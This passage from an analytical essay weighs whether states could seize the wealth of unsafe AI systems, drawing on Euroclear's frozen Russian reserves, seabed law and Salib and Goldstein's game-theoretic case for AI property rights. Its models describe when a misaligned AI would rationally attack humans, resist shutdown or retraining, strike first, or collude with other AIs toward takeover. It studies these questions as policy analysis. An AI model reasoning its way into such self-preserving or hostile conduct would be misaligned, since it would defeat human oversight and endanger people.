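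Still, General Aniline couldn't do anything for I.G. Farben during the long case, because the US government controlled it. In the growth model, stopping a company from serving its owner is most of what a seizure has to achieve. But an honest owner could also lose the use of a company for a generation before anyone proved anything.

### Russia's frozen reserves

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU and G7 countries froze about €300 billion in Russian assets, mostly central bank reserves. Most of these assets are at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments. It held €204 billion in sanctioned Russian assets at the end of September 2026, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Streit um 200 Milliarden Euro* (2026). About €13 billion of this belongs to private Russian investors, according to Banker.bg's *Euroclear облекчи правилата за притежателите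 на замразени руски ценни книжа* (2026).

The EU takes most of the profit that Euroclear makes on frozen Russian assets, but more than four and a half years after Russia invaded Ukraine, it has not taken the assets themselves. When a frozen bond matures or pays interest, Euroclear can't pass the cash on to Russia, so it invests the money. The EU's position is that Russia has no right to this income, which legally belongs to Euroclear. The investments earned about €5 billion in 2025 and €3.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

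Euroclear has paid the EU about €8 billion of this income in five instalments since July 2024, and the EU spends it on Ukraine. In 2024 the G7 also agreed to lend Ukraine about $50 billion and use future profits from the frozen assets to repay it. Euroclear set aside €2.4 billion for the EU in the first nine months of 2026. At that pace, the payments would take more than 60 years to equal the frozen sum.

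Russia's main legal argument is state immunity, the rule that one state's property is generally safe from another state's courts. Central bank reserves have especially strong protection. In December 2025 Russia's central bank called any direct or indirect use of its assets illegal on these grounds, according to the Greek news site Real.gr.

Supporters of confiscation reply that immunity protects property from courts, whereas here governments would do the confiscating. They also argue that states may take countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts that are lawful as a response to another state's violation. But countermeasures are supposed to push the offender back into compliance, so they should be reversible as far as possible. A freeze fits that rule well because governments can lift it. Confiscation is much harder to reconcile with the rule, unless one treats the confiscated assets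 as an advance on the reparations that Russia owes Ukraine.

As a compromise, the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to borrow the cash that had built up at Euroclear and lend it to Ukraine, which would repay the loan only if Russia paid reparations. Russia would keep its claim on Euroclear, so the Commission could say that it had confiscated nothing. On 12 December the EU made the freeze indefinite. Until then, all member states had to agree to renew it every six months, so any one of them could have released the money by refusing.

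Belgium feared that it would have to pay if Russia won in court or the EU lifted the freeze. It wanted the other members to guarantee those losses without a limit, but they refused. A week after extending the freeze, EU leaders decided to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine on the markets instead, and reserved the right to use the Russian assets later.

In May 2026 a Moscow court awarded Russia's central bank about €200 billion in damages against Euroclear, and a higher court rejected Euroclear's last appeal on 22 October. The central bank is also challenging the EU's indefinite freeze on its assets before the EU's court in Luxembourg. Euroclear spent €233 million in nine months dealing with sanctions and Russian countermeasures, mostly on provisions for claims in Russian courts. At the end of October, EU officials were again looking for ways to fund Ukraine, but they told the Kyiv Independent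 that using the assets was at the bottom of their list (*Russia's legal siege over assets continues*, 2026).

An AI system has no state immunity, so this obstacle would arise only if a government owned the assets. Belgium's other worries would remain. The custodian's country would face lawsuits and retaliation, and foreign investors might move their money elsewhere if they thought the country would seize it next.

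### The deep seabed

States don't need to take a resource from anyone if they agree on who owns it before anyone has it. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed treating the seabed beyond national waters as the common heritage of mankind. Parts of this seabed are covered in lumps that contain nickel, cobalt and manganese. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea adopted his principle. Under the convention, no state may claim this seabed, and the International Seabed Authority administers its minerals on behalf of humanity.

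A company that wants to mine needs a contract with the Authority and a member state to sponsor it. Under the original scheme, the company had to survey an area big enough for two mines, and the Authority reserved half for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. The convention also limited production, made companies sell their technology to the Enterprise, and required states to help finance the Enterprise's first mine. The United States and most other industrial countries refused to join on those terms.

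A 1994 agreement removed most of what they disliked. It ended the production limits and the compulsory sale of technology, and required the Enterprise to start with joint ventures instead of mining with governments' money. It also let small groups of states with special interests, such as the biggest consumers of the metals, block decisions. Germany, Japan, France and Britain then joined. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved it.

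In its first three decades the Authority issued about 30 exploration contracts but didn't allow any commercial mining, so it has had no mining revenue to share. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up mining licences under a 1980 American law that doesn't involve the Authority. Within days The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary to mine part of the Pacific seabed. The Authority objected that only it can grant such rights, but the United States considers seabed mining a freedom of the high seas.

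The convention forbids its members to recognise anyone's title to minerals mined outside its rules, though states have hardly tested this provision. If members enforced it, a company with only an American licence might find it hard to sell its metal in Europe or Asia. An AI agreement could similarly forbid members to recognise property rights acquired by running a prohibited AI system. A country outside the agreement could still shelter the system's assets, but members might not recognise the ownership of anyone who bought them. Members would need an exception for buyers who had no reason for suspicion, or ordinary trade would suffer.

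### Compute and AI wealth as common property

Nobody owned the seabed when states declared it common property, whereas companies already own nearly all the world's AI chips. Declaring existing chips common property would therefore be expropriation and would lead to the usual disputes about compensation. The Baruch Plan's proposal for international ownership of uranium would have faced a similar problem on a smaller scale.

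States could pool chips they buy or chips that haven't been made yet. The EU and its members already do this through a joint body, EuroHPC, which helped pay for JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Researchers in many countries can apply to use it. A global version of EuroHPC could give poorer countries a reason to join an agreement on unsafe AI, as the regional pools discussed at the Bridgetown summit were meant to do.

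A more ambitious option would be to copy the seabed's reserved areas by requiring anyone who built a large data centre to hand over a share of its capacity to an international body. Manganese can be left on the ocean floor for decades, but chips go out of date, so the body would need to start using its share at once. It would also have to know what its own customers were running.

Sharing AI-generated wealth is easier to agree on before anyone knows who will have it. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", a promise by AI companies to give away part of their profits if these ever became enormous, for example more than 1% of the world's output. A company that thinks such profits unlikely expects to give up little by signing. The seabed negotiations suggest that this willingness to share may not last. Industrial states accepted the principle of sharing in 1970, when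 mining seemed far off, but resisted the details once they thought their companies might soon start mining.

None of these schemes would take anything from an unsafe system that already had money. They would mainly help by making the legal alternative more attractive and by reducing the gains from an AI race.

### Who controlled the property

| Property | Where it was | What the takers got | Time taken |
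|---|---|---|---|
| Slave ships | At sea, within the British navy's reach | 567 ships and nearly 80,000 people freed | Days to months per ship, 50 years for the trade |
| German assets in Switzerland | With Swiss banks and companies | $28 million of an estimated $250–750 million | 6 years |
| General Aniline | In the United States | About $207 million of $329 million | 22 years, under American control |
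| Russian reserves | Mostly at Euroclear in Belgium | €8 billion in profits, none of the principal | More than 4 years so far |

Defeating Germany removed the government that would have defended German citizens' property, and gave Allied investigators access to German files. But the Allies could take the property only in countries they controlled. Likewise, winning a war against a state that sheltered unsafe AI would give the victors the data centres there, but not the money the AI kept in a neutral country.

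Britain's naval dominance let it seize property itself instead of waiting for another government to hand it over. No country has comparable reach over AI assets, although the United States comes closest, through the dollar, its cloud companies and its stablecoin issuers. Britain also began with its own slave traders, which made it easier to ask others to follow. The United States would have to start with its own AI developers, which are the world's leading ones, and its government has so far shown little interest. Matching Britain's spending of 2% of national income would cost the United States roughly $600 billion a year, more than the about $500 billion that unsafe systems own at the start of the growth model.

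Control of the custodian seems to matter most, and a state can have it without a war. The United States held General Aniline, and Euroclear is subject to Belgian law. If an AI system had assets in many states, only some would have a custodian that the states acting against it controlled. Assets held with an American stablecoin issuer would be easier to take than those at Euroclear, because no foreign central bank would be claiming immunity. A company with a nominee director could lead to a dispute over who really owned it, as Interhandel did. Taking a data centre in a holdout state would require that state's cooperation, as taking German assets in Swiss banks did in 1946. Bitcoin to which only the system had the key would have no custodian.

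The system could also choose where to put its money after seeing which states cooperate, just as slave traders chose which flags to sail under. States therefore have a strong reason to close the gaps between their rules before the first large seizure, because other systems would learn from it which assets are vulnerable.

Size limits this freedom somewhat. Russia had been under Western sanctions since 2014 and still kept about €300 billion where Western governments could freeze it, probably because few other markets could absorb so much. An unsafe system could hide $50 million in many places, but would find it much harder to keep $500 billion out of large banks and custodians. This partly offsets the effect of delay, which makes seizure harder in the growth model. But Belgium's caution suggests that host states may be most afraid to take the largest holdings. States would probably have to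 agree in advance to share the custodian's losses, which EU governments failed to do when Belgium asked.

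## Whether AI systems should be allowed to keep property

As states get better at taking an AI system's resources, the system may have less reason to behave well. No threat can deter a system that expects to lose everything whatever it does, and such a system might do best by striking first. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, therefore argue that people would be safer if capable AI systems could own property, make contracts and sue.

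Their argument concerns misaligned AI, meaning AI with some goals people don't share. The AI can plan strategically, and it is strong enough that it might defeat humanity but can't be sure of winning. The argument is based on incentives, not on a claim that such a system deserves property, so it would apply equally to a machine that felt nothing.

### The game before and after rights

An AI system today belongs to its developer, who has good reason to shut down or retrain a model that uses computing time to pursue its own goals. The police and courts would back the developer. A model that could foresee this would have a reason to resist.

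Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a game between an AI and humanity. Each side can either attack, meaning try to disable the other permanently, or hold back. Shutting down or retraining the AI counts as a human attack. The payoffs are invented, and the AI's is listed first in each pair.

| The AI | Humans | Payoffs without rights | Payoffs with rights and continuing trade |
|---|---|---|---|
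| Attacks | Attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 1,000 and 1,000 |
| Attacks | Hold back | 5,000 and 0 | 5,000 and 0 |
| Holds back | Attack | 0 and 5,000 | 0 and 5,000 |
| Holds back | Hold back | 3,000 and 3,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Without rights, the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack and get only 1,000 each. The result depends on four assumptions: a successful attacker gains the loser's resources, attacks destroy some of what is at stake, attacking is better than having to defend, and a war destroys more when both sides attack than when only one does.

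A right not to be deleted can keep the peace in one version of the game, but that peace is fragile. The right raises an obedient AI's payoff from 0 to 1,500 and lowers what humans get by exploiting it from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to rebelling, and humans still prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone, which gives them 3,000. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to keep the AI obedient. They would then get less than they do by leaving it alone, so no transfer would satisfy both sides. Humans would also always have a reason to take the concession back.

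Trade is different because both sides gain from it. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. In the model, each side gains 3 points from every exchange that both honour, so after 1,667 exchanges each has 5,001 points, slightly more than a successful attack would bring. Contracts need property rights, because an AI would gain nothing from a bargain if a government could afterwards take what the AI had received.

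Rights reduce the danger but don't eliminate it. If one side expects an attack, attacking is still its best response, so the game becomes a stag hunt, like the version of the US–China race in which each side would hold back if it trusted the other. The more trade is worth, the less trust the AI needs. If trade is worth 5,001 in total, the AI should hold back only if it is at least 99.9% sure that humans will. At 6,000 it needs to be 50% sure, and at 10,000 only 17%. A government that habitually expropriated property would reduce both the value of trade and the level of trust.

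The figure of 1,667 also assumes that a gain in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would generally just mean more exchanges, but this holds only while the discount is small. If each exchange is worth 0.06% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 5,000. That is a discount of about 20% a year for a system that trades once a day, and about 3% for one that trades once a week. A yearly risk that the government will change its mind has the same effect as discounting.

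Another weakness is that an attack yields the same 5,000 whenever it happens, although years of trade would have made both sides richer and so more tempting to rob. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade encourages peace between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares in an experiment became more likely to vote for peace. It is hard to know how much of this would apply to AI.

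### Wealth without violence

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, is more optimistic about trade. He thinks an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips could take a job and buy paperclips with its wages, whereas a violent takeover might fail and the AI could lose everything. More capable systems would earn higher wages, so they would have even less need for violence. Humans could live comfortably on their investments, even if their work was no longer worth much.

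One argument for letting AI systems keep property is that respect for property also protects humans later. AI systems become obsolete too, so today's systems might not want to set a precedent for robbing anyone who has fallen behind. If so, a state that expropriates AI while humans are strong may set a precedent that humans will regret.

Allowing an AI to earn money doesn't remove its incentive to steal. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips could make more of them with wages and undetected fraud than with wages alone. Property rights give it something to lose, but authorities still have to catch it. People also follow rules out of habit, conscience and a wish to fit in, and an AI may have none of these motives.

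### Why the two sides might fight anyway

War destroys resources, so two rational sides should normally be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a standard model from political science to examine when they would fail to find one. If an AI has a chance p of winning a war that would destroy a share d of all resources, it can expect p(1−d) from fighting, and humans can expect (1−p)(1−d). If p is 50% and d is 20%, each side expects 40%, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than 40%.

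The deal can fail if the AI and humans disagree about who would win a war. If the AI thinks it has a 70% chance and humans think they have a 60% chance, the AI will want at least 56% of the resources and humans at least 48%, which adds up to 104%. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely with AI because test scores are a poor guide to who would win, nobody has fought such a war before, and each side would have a reason to bluff.

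A deal can also fail because one side is growing stronger. Suppose the AI would have a 10% chance of winning a war this decade and a 90% chance in the next. Suppose also that war destroys 20% of resources and the winner keeps the rest until the end of the second decade. If humans fight now, they can expect 72% of resources in each decade, or 1.44 decades' worth. If they wait, they can get at most everything this decade and 28% in the next, because by then the AI would rather fight than accept less than 72%. Waiting therefore gives them at most 1.28 decades' worth. Humans would do better to attack now, and an AI that realised this might strike first.

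Some bargains change which side is stronger. Goldstein's examples are a right for AI to improve itself and an off switch that humans control. Property is arguably another, because a system that can buy chips becomes stronger with every successful trade. Salib and Goldstein argue that mutually beneficial trade avoids the trap of a rising power. I think that holds only if trade doesn't strengthen the AI much faster than it strengthens humans, and Christiano's growth argument gives reason to doubt that condition.

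### Paying systems to disclose their aims

A more limited proposal is to reward a misaligned system for helping humans stay in control. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* suggests two kinds of reward. A system that admitted it wanted to disempower people would get something almost immediately, such as computing time in a secure environment or money for a cause it cared about, but not resources it could use freely. A system that cooperated when it could have helped a takeover would get a much larger reward later, once people had solved alignment and could check what it had done.

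Developers already reward behaviour they want during training, but rewarding confessions of misalignment this way would teach models to confess whether or not they were misaligned. Training also can't correct a betrayal that nobody notices until it is too late, whereas a delayed payment can still reward a system whose loyalty people confirm only afterwards.

The proposal includes a simple condition for cooperation. Let C be the value of the payment to the AI and T the value of an AI takeover. Let w be the chance it gives humans of staying in control, and x the chance that its own betrayal would make them lose. It should cooperate if

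C × w > (T − C) × x

If T is 100, C is 10 and w is 80%, the AI should cooperate as long as x is below about 8.9%. If it thinks there is only a 10% chance that humans will pay, the expected value of C falls to 1 and the limit falls to 0.8%. If it trusts humans but expects other AI systems to pay it 10 after a successful takeover, the limit is 6.7%.

Payment therefore seems most promising for a system that can do little to bring about a takeover and would be satisfied with a limited amount. A system of roughly human ability might also find it easier to trust people than an unknown future AI, while more advanced systems might be able to make secret deals with each other. The proposal's suitably modest guess is that such payments are perhaps a hundredth to a thousandth as important as solving alignment.

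### A promise that a state can break

All of these arrangements depend on people keeping their word after they have got what they wanted. Once an AI has delivered the vaccine or confessed, a government gains in the short run by refusing to pay. Courts can enforce an ordinary contract against a company, but they can't do much about a government that changes the law. Salib and Goldstein concede that no court could enforce an agreement between humans and AI not to destroy each other.

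Legislation would be the simplest way to promise AI systems that they can keep property, but a later legislature could repeal it. A constitutional right would last longer. Salib and Goldstein recommend granting rights before AI is dangerous, roughly as soon as systems can use them for their own benefit. Humans could keep everything that a weak system produces, so giving up a share would show that they meant to cooperate.

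**A trust** would give the money to a trustee, who must use it for a stated purpose. The beneficiary doesn't have to be a legal person. American states let people set up trusts for their pets, with a human to enforce them. But in 2008 a judge cut the hotel owner Leona Helmsley's trust for her dog from $12 million to $2 million. A legislature could cut an AI's trust even further. Money held by a trustee in another country would be harder to seize, unless that country had joined an agreement to help seize AI assets.

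A reputation for paying might persuade later AI systems that they would be paid too. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* recommends written promises, a dedicated fund and prompt payment in the first cases. States sometimes protect their reputations in this way. Belgium was reluctant to use Russia's frozen reserves partly because it feared that other investors would leave. A model has less reason than an investor to believe what it reads, though, because its developer chooses much of its training data and may be testing it with an invented scenario.

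A government's promise to let an AI keep its money is more believable if the government can't take the money, but then the government also can't take it when the AI turns out to be dangerous. Delayed payment through a trust reduces this problem because neither the government nor the AI controls the money in the meantime. An independent panel could release it once the AI had kept its side of the agreement. This looks like the best available compromise, although it offers little to an AI with short-term goals.

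### When peace is not enough

The payoffs in the game measure how much each side gets, whereas the growth argument is about each side's share of the total. Humans can become richer every year and still lose control as their share shrinks. In the growth model, by the time unsafe systems with a tenfold advantage own half of all resources, everyone else's resources have grown to 2.5 to 3 times their original size. Someone who cares mainly about living standards might accept this. Christiano is concerned with who decides what happens in the long run, and honest trade could shift that decision to AI just as effectively as theft.

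Trade protects people only while an AI gains from trading with them. Salib and Goldstein hope that comparative advantage will keep human work valuable even when AI is better at everything. In their example, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 because her half hour is worth $500. An AI with too few chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers so that it can use its chips for more valuable work.

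The AI would pay a person no more for a job than the value of the chip time it would need to do the job itself. That limit rises as chips become more useful for other work and falls as the job takes less chip time. It may not be enough for a person to live on. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade could break down if the AI were short of something people also need, such as energy. The AI would then have a reason to take the power supply and let people starve.

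Salib and Goldstein also accept that rights could make matters worse if a moderately strong system used its earnings to become so strong that it no longer feared or needed people. They think rights are more likely to reduce risk, because in their game-theoretic model such a system would attack anyway if it had no rights. But if developers could control the system for years without giving it property, the rights would create a danger instead of postponing one. Salib and Goldstein classify most systems that can be controlled this way as weak and say extra resources would make little difference to them. However, nobody knows how to tell in advance which systems are weak in this sense.

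Withdrawing rights later could be difficult. Salib and Goldstein are probably right to expect people to unite against AI rights after a violent attack, but a gradual rise in AI wealth might never unite them. By the time voters became worried, millions of them might work for AI-owned companies or hold shares in them. If people withdrew every system's rights because one had attacked, law-abiding systems would lose their property too, and a system that foresaw this would have less reason to obey the law.

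### Rules between full ownership and none

A cap on ownership is the most direct answer to the growth argument. A cap on each system would be easy to evade, since a system could copy itself or split its money among companies. A cap on the total that all AI systems own would avoid this, but officials would have to find the money and then decide which system gives up what.

Limits on how AI systems use their property may do more. In the growth model, only reinvested money compounds, so a system that spent all its wages on searching for prime numbers would pose much less of a problem than one that bought data centres. The law could let AI systems spend money but not invest it. Salib and Goldstein would also forbid systems to improve themselves without human oversight or to buy weapons and political influence. They oppose giving AI systems a right to privacy or a right to copy themselves freely,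 and would consider requiring them to log how they use computing power. Limits on spending would be hard to enforce, because an AI system could pay a company or charity to do the forbidden things for it.

Taxes have the advantage that everyone can know the rate beforehand, so collecting them doesn't break a promise. Salib and Goldstein warn that a very high rate would make property rights trivial. Their game gives a rough idea of how much a tax would weaken the incentive to cooperate. In the table, the tax rate on the 3 points an AI earns per exchange is the share of yearly gains that authorities would have to take to keep unsafe systems' relative share constant.

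| Productivity advantage | Tax on gains | AI's gain per exchange | Exchanges before trade beats attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 0% | 3 | 1,667 |
| 10% | 9% | 2.7 | About 1,830 |
| Twofold | 50% | 1.5 | About 3,330 |
| Tenfold | 90% | 0.3 | About 16,700 |

A 9% tax hardly changes the AI's incentives. Under a 90% tax, trade would be worth more than an attack to a system that trades once a day only if it discounted the future by less than about 2% a year, instead of 20%. These numbers come from combining two very simple models, so only the pattern deserves any confidence, but it fits Christiano's view of small and large efficiency gaps.

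Confiscation after a proven breach is consistent with the case for AI property rights. Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to own property partly so that courts have something to take. Fines could then rise with the seriousness of an offence, which isn't possible if every offence leads to deletion. They would base the penalty on how far the breach moved the system towards uncontrollable power, since such a breach may not have hurt anyone yet. The system would need a fair hearing, or it would have no reason to expect good behaviour to protect it. Confiscation wouldn't restrain a system that grows rich legally, so it would have to be combined with a tax or limits on investment.

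### If some systems have interests of their own

So far the case for letting AI keep property has rested on what is good for people. The moral question is whether taking the property could also wrong the AI. Philosophers disagree about what a being needs in order to be wronged. According to Salib and Goldstein, some think consciousness is enough, while others think a being must also be able to feel pleasure or pain. On another view, having goals that can succeed or fail is enough, which would include many more AI systems. Scientists have no agreed test for consciousness in a machine.

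Having interests doesn't automatically bring a right to property. Animals can suffer, and the law protects them from cruelty without letting them own anything. Young children can own property, but adults manage it for them. It might be reasonable for a guardian to manage property for an AI whose interests seemed real but whose judgement nobody trusted.

If an AI had interests, the harm of seizing its property would depend on what officials took. Taking spare savings might only frustrate some of its plans, but taking the money that paid for its servers could stop it from running at all, which might be closer to killing it than to fining it. An AI that had earned its money through work it would not have chosen could also have a claim to payment, much as a person would after forced labour. An AI that had stolen its money would have no such claim, even if it had feelings.

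Copying makes it harder to decide whether AI systems should be allowed to keep property. If a thousand copies of a model share an account and one commits a crime, confiscating the account also punishes 999 innocent copies. If all the copies count as the same individual, confiscation punishes only the offender, but then deleting 999 of them might not count as a death.

Salib and Goldstein prefer that AI rights not depend on these questions. They doubt that people will grant rights out of kindness when doing so requires sacrifice, and point to factory farming. They also think that letting AI systems choose what to buy may serve their welfare better than having people guess what is good for them. But they say that taking away rights granted for human safety has lower moral stakes than taking away a person's rights. This argument is convincing only if the systems have no interests that matter.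 If they do, a state would need a better reason to seize their property than no longer finding the bargain useful.
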